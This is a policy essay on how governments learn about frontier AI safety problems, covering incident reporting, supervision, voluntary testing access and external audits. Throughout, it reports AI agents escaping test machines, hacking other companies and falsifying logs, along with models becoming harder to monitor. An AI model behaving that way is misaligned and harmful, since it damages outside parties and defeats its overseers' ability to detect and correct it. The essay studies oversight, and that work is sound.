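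Companies still have good reasons to look for incidents. An agent that escapes can damage the developer's network and expose the developer to lawsuits. Large developers in California must also follow the commitments in their own frameworks on identifying critical safety incidents. Signatories to the EU code are likewise expected to have methods for finding serious incidents. Neither rule guarantees a thorough search. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on September 18, refers to agents that worked to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months".

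### Wider triggers and near misses

The most direct fix is to define incidents by events that engineers can observe. A law could require a report whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, uses credentials nobody gave it, or disables or falsifies a log. The developer would no longer have to decide whether the event demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the agent hacked another company, that company's logs could also show whether the developer should have reported it.

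Simple triggers will catch many trivial events, such as an agent downloading a harmless software package through a badly configured firewall. Cal OES has defended the present threshold by saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Companies could also design their tests to avoid the triggers, for example by giving agents permission to go anywhere so that nothing they do is technically unauthorized.

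A requirement to report near misses would tell officials more about unsafe practices. They would learn about the badly isolated test machines the first time an agent found the open path, even if it did nothing there. Under the EU code, a report on a serious incident should describe related patterns the company has detected, including near misses, but officials get that information only after something serious has happened.

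The main objection to near-miss reporting is the volume of reports. Suppose six developers each send 200 near-miss reports a year, and 12 of the 1,200 reveal a serious weakness. At half a day per report, reviewing them all would take 600 working days a year, or nearly three full-time staff. A new office with only a few specialists could easily miss a serious case. A company may also over-report deliberately so that it can later say it told the regulator.

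A duty to report near misses may also change what staff write down. If every odd log entry could become a report, managers might encourage people to raise doubts by phone instead of in writing. One compromise is to require immediate reports only for the clearest triggers, and a periodic list of everything else. Officials would get the list late but could still use it to spot the same weakness at several companies.

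### Duties to detect and powers to investigate

Neither change helps if a company does not look for incidents. A duty to detect would require developers to record their agents' network activity and review the records within a fixed number of days. An incident would count as discovered when a competent review would have found it, so a company would gain nothing by failing to look.

This would be expensive for companies that run very large numbers of agents, and the required methods could quickly become outdated. A company could comply and still miss the incident, as the falsified logs in the Hugging Face case suggest. Someone would also have to examine the company's systems to establish what a competent review would have found.

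Checking an incident report requires powers to investigate. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review reports but gives it no power to demand logs or interview engineers. In the OpenAI case, the public learned the details from the company and investigators it had invited. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated the incident. Those limits excluded the questions a regulator would most want answered if it suspected an unsafe practice. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced his own investigation, which does not depend on the company's invitation.

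Stronger powers could reduce the number of reports. If every report might lead to a search of the company's records, companies have more to lose by reporting, and in the Kaplow and Shavell model fewer come forward. Aviation deals with this by investigating causes separately from fault. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents without assigning legal liability, and claimants cannot use its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. California could give Cal OES a similar role and leave penalties to the Attorney General, but companies would have reason to trust the separation only if the law restricted what Cal OES could pass on. At present, Cal OES may send incident reports to other state agencies and the federal government.

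### Protection for those who report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group prepared for Governor Newsom before SB 53 passed, recommended reporting harmful events through a system like those used in aviation and healthcare. Developers would have to report and users could do so voluntarily, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. SB 53 requires developers to report and gives the public a way to do so, but it lacks the protection from penalties that encourages people in aviation to admit mistakes.

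Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics in the United States can report errors and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it and removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can fine pilots and suspend their certificates, funds the system but does not receive the names. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

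A separate FAA program is a closer match for AI developers because it applies to companies. It lets an airline avoid a civil penalty by disclosing an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stopping it at once and making a lasting fix that the agency accepts.

Waiving the penalty for breaches that developers report themselves would change their incentives under SB 53. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $500,000, including an expected penalty of $350,000 because the report would reveal that it had breached its own framework. If the expected penalty for staying silent is $200,000, the developer won't report. If the state waived the penalty for the framework breach, reporting would cost $150,000 and the developer would report. The state would give up a possible fine but learn about the breach.

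Companies could use the protection to excuse careless work, or report early just to secure immunity. Aviation's conditions reduce these risks by excluding deliberate violations and requiring a fix. An AI rule would need similar conditions, and probably a limit on how often a company could claim protection for the same weakness.

Anonymity is harder to transfer from aviation to AI. Removing a pilot's name protects them because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a description of a model or test environment could identify one. Waiving state penalties also would not stop customers from leaving or victims from suing. Protection would probably work best for near misses, where nobody has suffered damage and a company has less to fear from a court.

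### What came of Executive Order N-9-26

Newsom's order gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16, 2026, to make its recommendations. Among other things, the agency had to consider extending the definition of a critical safety incident to a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those that large developers had recently disclosed.

The agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on the day it was due, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report recommends that companies report more kinds of incident and do so within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also recommends extending whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, which should make companies that hide incidents more likely to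 get caught. In the November 18 press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the California governor's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

The wider definition would probably matter more than the shorter deadline. In the earlier example of the misconfigured test machines, staff discover the break-out on June 1. A 48-hour deadline would move the report from June 16 to June 3, so the state would hear 94 days after the misconfiguration began instead of 107. Under the present definition, the state might never hear about the break-out if it injured nobody.

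The report also proposes letting state officials order the immediate shutdown of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic threat. After each such order, Cal OES would have to investigate and update its safety guidance. This investigative role would be limited to emergencies. Officials would probably not order a shutdown if an agent copied some files from another company and stopped, so Cal OES would still depend on the developer's account of such an incident.

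None of these changes is binding without legislation, and California's lawmakers could not introduce new bills until they returned to Sacramento on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Until they pass a bill, SB 53's four categories and 15-day deadline continue to apply.

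## Briefings, meetings and voluntary testing

Officials receive an incident report only if an event fits a legal definition. Bank supervisors don't have to wait for such a report, and *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay by Peter Wills for the research organization GovAI, argues that governments should oversee AI companies in much the same way.

### The case for supervision

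Wills models both parts of supervision, information-gathering and discretion, on banking. A bank supervisor can read internal risk assessments, observe meetings, interview employees at any level and review a new product before it goes on sale. If something looks wrong, the supervisor can offer informal guidance, require a change, delay a launch or begin formal enforcement.

For AI, Wills proposes that legislators ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the company submits to supervision. Officials would start by requiring regular reports and ask for more information when something worried them. At first, they might mainly share good safety practices among developers. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

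His main reason is that AI changes quickly. Supervisors can change their questions as they learn, whereas legislators who write detailed rules have to guess what will be dangerous in a few years. For example, a supervisor who heard that some test machines could reach the internet could ask the company to close the connection that week, even if no law mentioned network settings. Wills adds that many of the most serious risks are still speculative, and supervision lets governments watch for them without restricting useful work too early. Supervisors could also learn about a company's unannounced capabilities and how it uses its own models. Companies would have a reason to be open, because officials who can escalate can also be more lenient with firms that cooperate.

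*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also borrows from finance. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large AI developers as companies, including their procedures and activities, instead of setting rules for each model. American law already does this in banking and insurance, where risky products change quickly. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems. Officials could get to know so few companies fairly well. But Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the rules should require, so their argument supports watching companies more than giving officials wide discretion.

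Wills concedes that this discretion has risks. Supervisors may become too deferential to the companies, a weak form of regulatory capture, especially when those companies pay much better than the government. They may make arbitrary or biased decisions, or impede useful products by being too strict. Companies may not know how to comply, because compliance depends partly on an official's judgement. Supervisors who hold developers' secrets also become targets for hackers.

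He thinks careful design and good hiring can manage these dangers. But his full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, reserves supervision for cases where no other form of regulation would work, the goal matters more than the risks of discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal. He believes frontier AI meets all three conditions. The first is the hardest to establish, because governments have barely tried the alternatives.

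European and American laws fall well short of what Wills proposes. Officials still get much of their information through voluntary contact with companies. They can learn some of what a supervisor would this way, but such contact gives them no power to demand information.

### What informal contact consists of

Some of this contact is ordinary conversation, such as a private briefing after something has gone wrong, a regular call, or a meeting about how to comply with a new rule. The AI Office worked largely this way in its first year of overseeing general-purpose models. The AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. In the meantime, the office held "informal compliance dialogues" with companies, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents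 model providers, calls the approach "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Governments also test models by agreement with developers. The UK AI Security Institute receives models from major developers before release, as The Indian Express reports in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Its American counterpart announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as its parent agency, NIST, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

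The newer agreements allow tests before and after release. Developers may also supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These versions keep refusals from hiding what a model can do.

Such tests reveal little about how a developer isolates its own machines, but an official who has seen a model exceed its instructions has good reason to ask how the developer contains it. The British institute, for example, published findings on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In this case, though, Anthropic had already disclosed that its agents had broken into other organizations.

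### The July 2026 briefings

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On July 31, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them of the incidents privately before making them public and would supply more information, The Indian Express reported. The officials had not yet decided whether to "follow up more formally".

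The companies held these briefings before the Commission's enforcement powers began. One was about an event that, in Cal OES's view, OpenAI did not have to report under California law. In at least that case, European officials learned something informally that they would not have learned through California's reporting requirement.

The officials gave the order of events but no dates, so they may have heard weeks before the public or only hours before. When they were briefed, the attacks were over and Hugging Face had already announced its break-in. A company that is about to publish loses little by telling officials first, so the briefings are weak evidence that either company would have told them about an incident it hoped to keep quiet.

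Formal requests for information followed in late August. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) cites without independent verification in *AI must remain under human direction*.

On November 6, the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had received incident reports from both companies but lacked an overall view, and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission also asked how the companies had changed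 their safety practices in response, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Fourteen weeks after officials described the briefings, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been. Some of them may have become known only after July. Virkkunen also said that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

### Access to GPT-5.5 Cyber and Mythos

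In May 2026, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier welcomed the offer and named the AI Office, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Commission's digital policy department as possible recipients. Talks were going more slowly with Anthropic, which had limited the release of its Mythos model because it was so good at finding security flaws. The Commission had held "four to five meetings" with the company without securing access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, Regnier avoided the question.

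By June 5, weeks after making its offer, OpenAI was opening a limited preview to vetted European businesses, governments and EU institutions, including the AI Office, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI GPT-5.5-Cyber Reaches EU* (2026). The preview would let officials try the model but would not by itself show them the company's test records or how it set up its machines.

Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May, but the two sides still had to agree on terms. One question was how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while the agency used the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. Commission officials had traveled to San Francisco for the talks. The White House then restricted foreign access to Mythos, which further complicated the talks.

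On September 10, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, more than three months after Anthropic's offer. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) adds that the agency would not get the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on September 1. By then, ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

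Anthropic did not control the American restrictions, and a company has good reason to be careful about who receives a powerful hacking tool, so it would be too simple to call OpenAI open and Anthropic secretive. Regnier gave no specifics when a reporter asked how the Commission would secure such a model. Still, European officials spent months negotiating for access that a mandatory testing rule would have entitled them to.

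The access also went to ENISA, but the AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. If ENISA found that Mythos 5 tended to leave its test environment, it would have to tell the AI Office before that office could question Anthropic about it.

### Why a conversation can be faster

A company can tell a regulator about a near miss on a call without deciding whether it legally counts as an incident, admitting that anyone broke a rule, or having lawyers draft a filing. This helps most when staff know only part of what happened. An engineer can say that some log entries look strange and promise to call back, whereas companies usually don't send a written report until someone has checked the facts.

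Officials can also ask follow-up questions immediately. If a developer on a call gave only the short description that California's incident form requires, an official would probably ask how the agent had reached the internet and whether other machines had the same settings. To ask the same questions in a formal request, the Commission would need to give a legal justification and set a deadline for the reply.

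A call may save little time if the company has already discovered the problem. In the earlier example of the misconfigured test machines, a call the day after staff found the problem would come only two days before New York's deadline.

A conversation saves much more time if it prompts someone to check for a problem. Suppose an official asks on a routine call in mid-March whether any test machine can reach the internet. If an engineer checks and finds the open path, the company can close it about two weeks before the agent would have escaped on April 1. An incident report could not have done this because no incident had happened yet.

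Officials who talk to several developers can also pass warnings between them. If one company says that an agent escaped through a tool for downloading software, an official can ask the others about similar tools without naming the source. Those companies could then fix the weakness before it causes an incident.

### Where informal contact fails

In a voluntary briefing, the company decides what to bring up. Officials who don't know to ask about test machines could hold monthly calls for a year without hearing about them. In the United States, knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is a crime even in an informal meeting, but leaving out a subject generally isn't unless the speaker has a legal duty to disclose it. In the EU, the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a formal request, but that penalty probably would not apply to a voluntary briefing.

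Testers can also lose access at short notice. Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that the British institute did not get to test before release, according to ITPro, although the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at around the same time. Later in September, reports emerged that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers until it had completed a review. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

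The Trump administration then reversed its request, according to an October 11 Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Later that month Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported. The disruption was brief, but even a gap of a few weeks can cover an entire model release, as it did with Mythos 5.1.

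Conversations tend to leave a poor record. If an engineer mentions an open network path and the official doesn't write it down, the warning may be lost when the official changes jobs. Other agencies and courts may not be able to establish what the company said. Detailed minutes would help, but companies might speak less freely if they expected the minutes to be disclosed in a lawsuit. Officials could keep a short log of each concern and the promised fix, which would preserve the warning without recording every remark.

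Finally, officials who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to upset it. An institute that wants early access to the next model has a reason to phrase its findings gently. There is little direct evidence of this in AI. The British institute published its findings on Mythos 5 within weeks of being left out of the tests of Mythos 5.1, but this does not show that Anthropic was retaliating, as the company had told the institute that no organization outside the United States had access to the newer model.

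### Evidence from banking

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) examines whether supervisors go easy on the companies they oversee. It compares how federal and state supervisors treated the same American banks. The two take turns examining each bank on a timetable set by law, so a bank cannot choose the gentler examiner, and both use the same rating scale.

Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors. More lenient state supervision was associated with higher rates of bank failure. The researchers linked the leniency to the weight that state supervisors gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. They found no support for the theory that supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the industry.

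California's officials could face similar local pressure, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the state. The AI Office mostly oversees foreign companies, so it has fewer local jobs to protect, but it has had to negotiate with them for access to their models.

*Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2019) provides more direct evidence of capture. Regulators were 44.7% less likely to begin enforcement action against American banks that lobbied than against those that did not, even though the lobbying banks were riskier and performed worse. However, lobbying differs from a routine supervisory meeting, and banks that lobby may differ from other banks in ways that are hard to measure.

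Evidence from banking also suggests that close supervision works. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses data on how Federal Reserve supervisors spent their time. The largest banks in each Fed district received more attention than their size, complexity and risk alone would explain, so a bank could get more attention than a similar bank elsewhere simply because it had smaller neighbors. Compared with matched banks, those that received more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. This suggests that supervision need not stifle useful business.

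The supervisors in these studies had legal powers over banks that the British institute does not have over AI developers. Supporters of supervision argue that such powers make companies more candid in informal contact, because they gain less by withholding something that officials can demand anyway. The study of rotating supervisors offers some support for this argument. Banks reported worse asset quality when federal supervisors were in charge, which suggests that tougher supervisors got them to acknowledge more of their bad loans.

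The AI Office has had powers of this kind since August 2026. According to Mondaq, it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined its informal dialogues. Other companies may conclude that talking to the office is worthwhile, or that attending meetings is enough to avoid harder questions, although OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests after cooperating.

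Penalties do little to deter false answers if officials cannot tell that the answers are false. Campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament note in an open letter to EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk, they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results.

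## How a formal audit is designed and who pays for it

In a formal audit, people from outside the company check what its staff have told officials. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist. Outsiders had tested many models, but usually only once, and had paid much less attention to how the companies managed their risks. Since then, Illinois has passed a law that requires annual audits from 2028, and six technology companies have promised the White House that they will bring in external auditors.

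### From scope to follow-up

An audit begins with its scope, meaning the systems, teams and risks that the auditors will examine. If the contract covers only a developer's flagship product, the auditors have no reason to look at the machines on which the company tests unreleased agents. Brundage and colleagues call the likely result an abstraction error, in which readers take an accurate finding about one part of the company as a verdict on the whole. This mistake is easy to make because a developer has many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to consider the whole company and to be free to widen the scope if they find something odd.

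The criteria are the standards the company has to meet. They can come from laws, international standards, good industry practice or the company's own promises. Fixing them before the tests begin stops either side from picking a standard that the results happen to satisfy. "No test machine can contact an outside address without written approval" is a much better criterion than "Agents work in a secure environment", because people can argue about what "secure" means.

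Next, the auditors collect evidence, such as documents, logs, interviews and written representations, which are formal statements by staff that something is true. They check this against evidence the company did not prepare for them. They might rerun a sample of its evaluations, or log on to a test machine and try to reach the internet. Trying this takes a few minutes and could settle a question that remains open after reading a long policy document. Financial auditors who cannot get the evidence they need must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

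The company then sees the draft findings and can correct factual errors. Companies are probably most tempted to press for gentler wording at this point, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document the company's objections. The final report should state what the auditors examined, what they left out and why, how confident they are, and how they reached their conclusions. Under the proposal, the board and executives would get the full text, the public would get a summary or a redacted version, and regulators would get the full text only in some cases.

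Finally, the company fixes what the auditors found. Brundage and colleagues expect companies will often be able to do this before the report comes out. This is good for safety, but a regulator could then read a clean report without learning that some test machines had been open to the internet for months. The regulator would then have no reason to ask other developers about the same weakness. Requiring auditors to list the serious problems they found, including those the company has since fixed, would prevent this with little extra work.

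### Following a framework and having a good one

An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety framework or judge whether the framework is good enough. Suppose the framework requires a monthly review of how well the test machines are isolated from the internet. An auditor checking compliance would look for twelve dated reviews and might find all of them. But if each reviewer had only read the settings file and never tried to connect, the company could pass the audit even if every machine could reach the internet. An auditor judging adequacy would ask whether such a review could detect internet access at all.

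Compliance is easier to audit consistently, because two competent auditors should count the same number of reviews. But companies that have promised very little have the easiest time passing a compliance audit.

Judging adequacy avoids that problem but requires a standard from outside the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both, but acknowledge that no criteria for frontier AI are yet both widely accepted and detailed enough. Until then, two honest auditors could disagree about the same framework, and a company could hire whichever one it expected to be more lenient. One compromise would be for auditors to give a formal opinion on compliance and add written comments on adequacy, without a pass or fail, so that regulators would at least learn about the auditors' concerns.

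### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much readers can rely on an audit's conclusion. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the readiness dates are their forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditors examine | What they can and cannot rule out | Readiness |
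|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One AI system, mainly by sending it requests from outside, plus some internal information about it | Can find glaring problems in that system; takes the company's statements largely on trust | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; about $1 million or more | One or more systems in greater depth, internal safety documents, past incidents, and staff in several teams | Can find negligence and gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled; cannot rule out sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
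| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All of the company's activities, with continuous monitoring | Can find most concealment and undisclosed major training runs; could miss extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027, if large investments began soon |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, including the computing hardware, with several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Can find deliberate deception by a well-resourced company; could miss completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

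They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When they wrote, AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, partly because the tools for proving how a company has used its computers were not ready. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at AAL-1.

AAL-1 auditors would probably miss the badly isolated test machines, because they concentrate on one system and rely on the company's statements for most other things. AAL-2 auditors would have a fair chance of finding them if their sample included some of the machines. If they examined five of twenty test environments and only one was open, they would have a one in four chance of picking it. Interviewing an engineer who already had doubts might improve those odds. AAL-3 auditors could examine any system they liked and would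 probably find the path, though perhaps not in time to stop the first agent from using it.

The higher levels are also meant to detect deliberate deception. Auditors at the two lower levels look mainly for mistakes and carelessness, and they assume that nobody is deceiving them. They may therefore find a network setting that everyone has overlooked but miss a training run that the company has hidden.

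### What Illinois and California require

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), the audits apply to large developers, which the law defines by the same computing power and revenue thresholds that California uses.

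The Illinois law's first provisions take effect on January 1, 2027, but they only require annual disclosure statements and ban material misrepresentations. The duties to publish a framework, report incidents and undergo audits start a year later, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Legislators had originally planned to start them in 2027. The first audit reports may not arrive until late 2028 or even 2029.

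The auditors will check whether a developer complies with its framework, but it is less clear how much of their reports the state will see. National Law Review says that developers must publish redacted summaries and send the full reports to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Hunton's wording suggests that officials, like the public, will get only the summarized and redacted version. If so, they could miss the most useful finding in a report, because a developer could plausibly redact a description of its weak test machines for security reasons. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

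California dropped the audit requirement from SB 53, but its legislators have considered how to regulate auditors. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the Attorney General approve private organizations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection could attract companies that would otherwise avoid outside scrutiny, but they would have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

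AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by auditors. Neither bill, in that form, would have required frontier developers to hire auditors. Legislators had until August 31, 2026, to pass bills from that session, and any that did not become law have lapsed.

### The European code and the White House Accord

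The EU's Code of Practice already requires outside scrutiny of models, though not of companies. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks. A company can skip these tests if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process. The company can also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. This second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it could reduce the pressure on companies to help train more.

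The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is closer to a company audit. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers. First, each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment and make sure they do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team is to check that these controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator is to check them again. Fourth, an independent board committee is to receive reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

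This covers the badly isolated test machines more directly than the Illinois law, because it mentions access to technical systems and applies during training. However, the external auditor only has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides how they are intended to operate. Under the four layers, the auditor's report also goes to the board, with no mention of a regulator. If the auditor found an open path, officials would learn of it only if the company chose to tell them or another law required it to.

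The Accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. At a meeting on December 3, the signatories and the administration agreed that the companies would hire their external auditors by December 31, 2026, and aim to have their board committees meet by the end of January, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports.

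OpenAI had already signed agreements with four evaluators in November, and it linked those agreements to the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each evaluator will do. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models during training. The evaluators will get source code, training data and conversations with researchers, which is far more access than an AAL-1 audit requires. But each evaluator's subject is fairly narrow, and none of these descriptions includes judging the company as a whole.

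### Internal audit

The second layer of the Accord resembles an internal audit function, which most large companies have for their finances. Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they check. Jonas Schuett argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that such auditors could find weak risk management, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

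Internal auditors can also find problems sooner than outsiders, because they already have accounts on the company's systems and don't need a contract or confidentiality agreement before they start. In the example of the machines that engineers misconfigured on March 1, an internal auditor who checked each new test environment within two weeks would find the open path by mid-March, before an agent escaped on April 1. An external auditor who came once a year would find it, on average, about six months after it opened.

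The accounting fraud at the telecommunications company WorldCom shows why internal auditors need a way to bypass management. In 2002, an internal audit team led by Cynthia Cooper uncovered about $3.8 billion in false accounting at the company. The external auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. When the chief financial officer asked Cooper to postpone her work, she took the matter to the head of the board's audit committee. A single case can't show that internal auditors usually outperform external ones.

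Schuett warns that senior managers can capture an internal audit function, and that it depends on people who can recognize a bad practice. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal auditors independent enough to reassure outsiders. The board may also learn of an unsafe practice from its auditors and not tell the regulator. The EU code requires signatories to assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board that the company's risk management is adequate, so the AI Office at least knows whose reports to ask for. Regular access to those reports would give officials some of the earliest warnings available, but it might also lead internal auditors to write more cautiously.

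### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Some of the best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested a different arrangement with 473 plants.

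About half the plants kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent independent technicians to repeat some of the measurements (back-checking). In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. According to back-checks, the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, as they might if the auditors had picked numbers that would pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, which suggests that the system mattered more than the auditors' character.

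Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear once the regulator knew how much they polluted.

Under the old system, audits cost money, but a clean report gave the regulator almost no information about whether a plant was breaking the limit. If every violation that auditors reported was real, then 52 of every 93 plants with a clean report were breaking it, or about 56%. Among all plants, the share was 59%.

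### A market with ten clients

Frontier developers also choose and pay their auditors, and the new rules do little to change this. Illinois has them retain an independent third party, and the Accord has them find a partner. Brundage and colleagues warn that this arrangement has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and they wanted to see progress toward alternatives by the end of 2026. They add that making the fee independent of the result isn't enough, because auditors may still think a harsh report will lose them the next contract.

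Other industries often limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. This hardly works in a market of about ten developers, because a firm that audits only frontier developers would need all ten as clients to meet a 10% limit, even if each pays the same fee. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of work. Large accounting firms could easily meet the limit but may know little about AI agents, and the small specialists who understand them could go bankrupt if they lost a single client.

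Paying auditors centrally should be the easiest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. A state could charge each developer a fee and pay the auditors itself. At roughly $1 million each, AAL-2 audits of ten developers would cost about $10 million a year. This equals the annual budget of the federal center that tests AI models, but it is small for companies that each earn more than $500 million.

Random assignment of auditors would be less effective than in Gujarat, because there may be only three or four qualified firms, and some of them will have conflicts of interest. A developer could often guess which firm it would get. But it could not dismiss an auditor for a harsh report, and that protection is probably the more important benefit.

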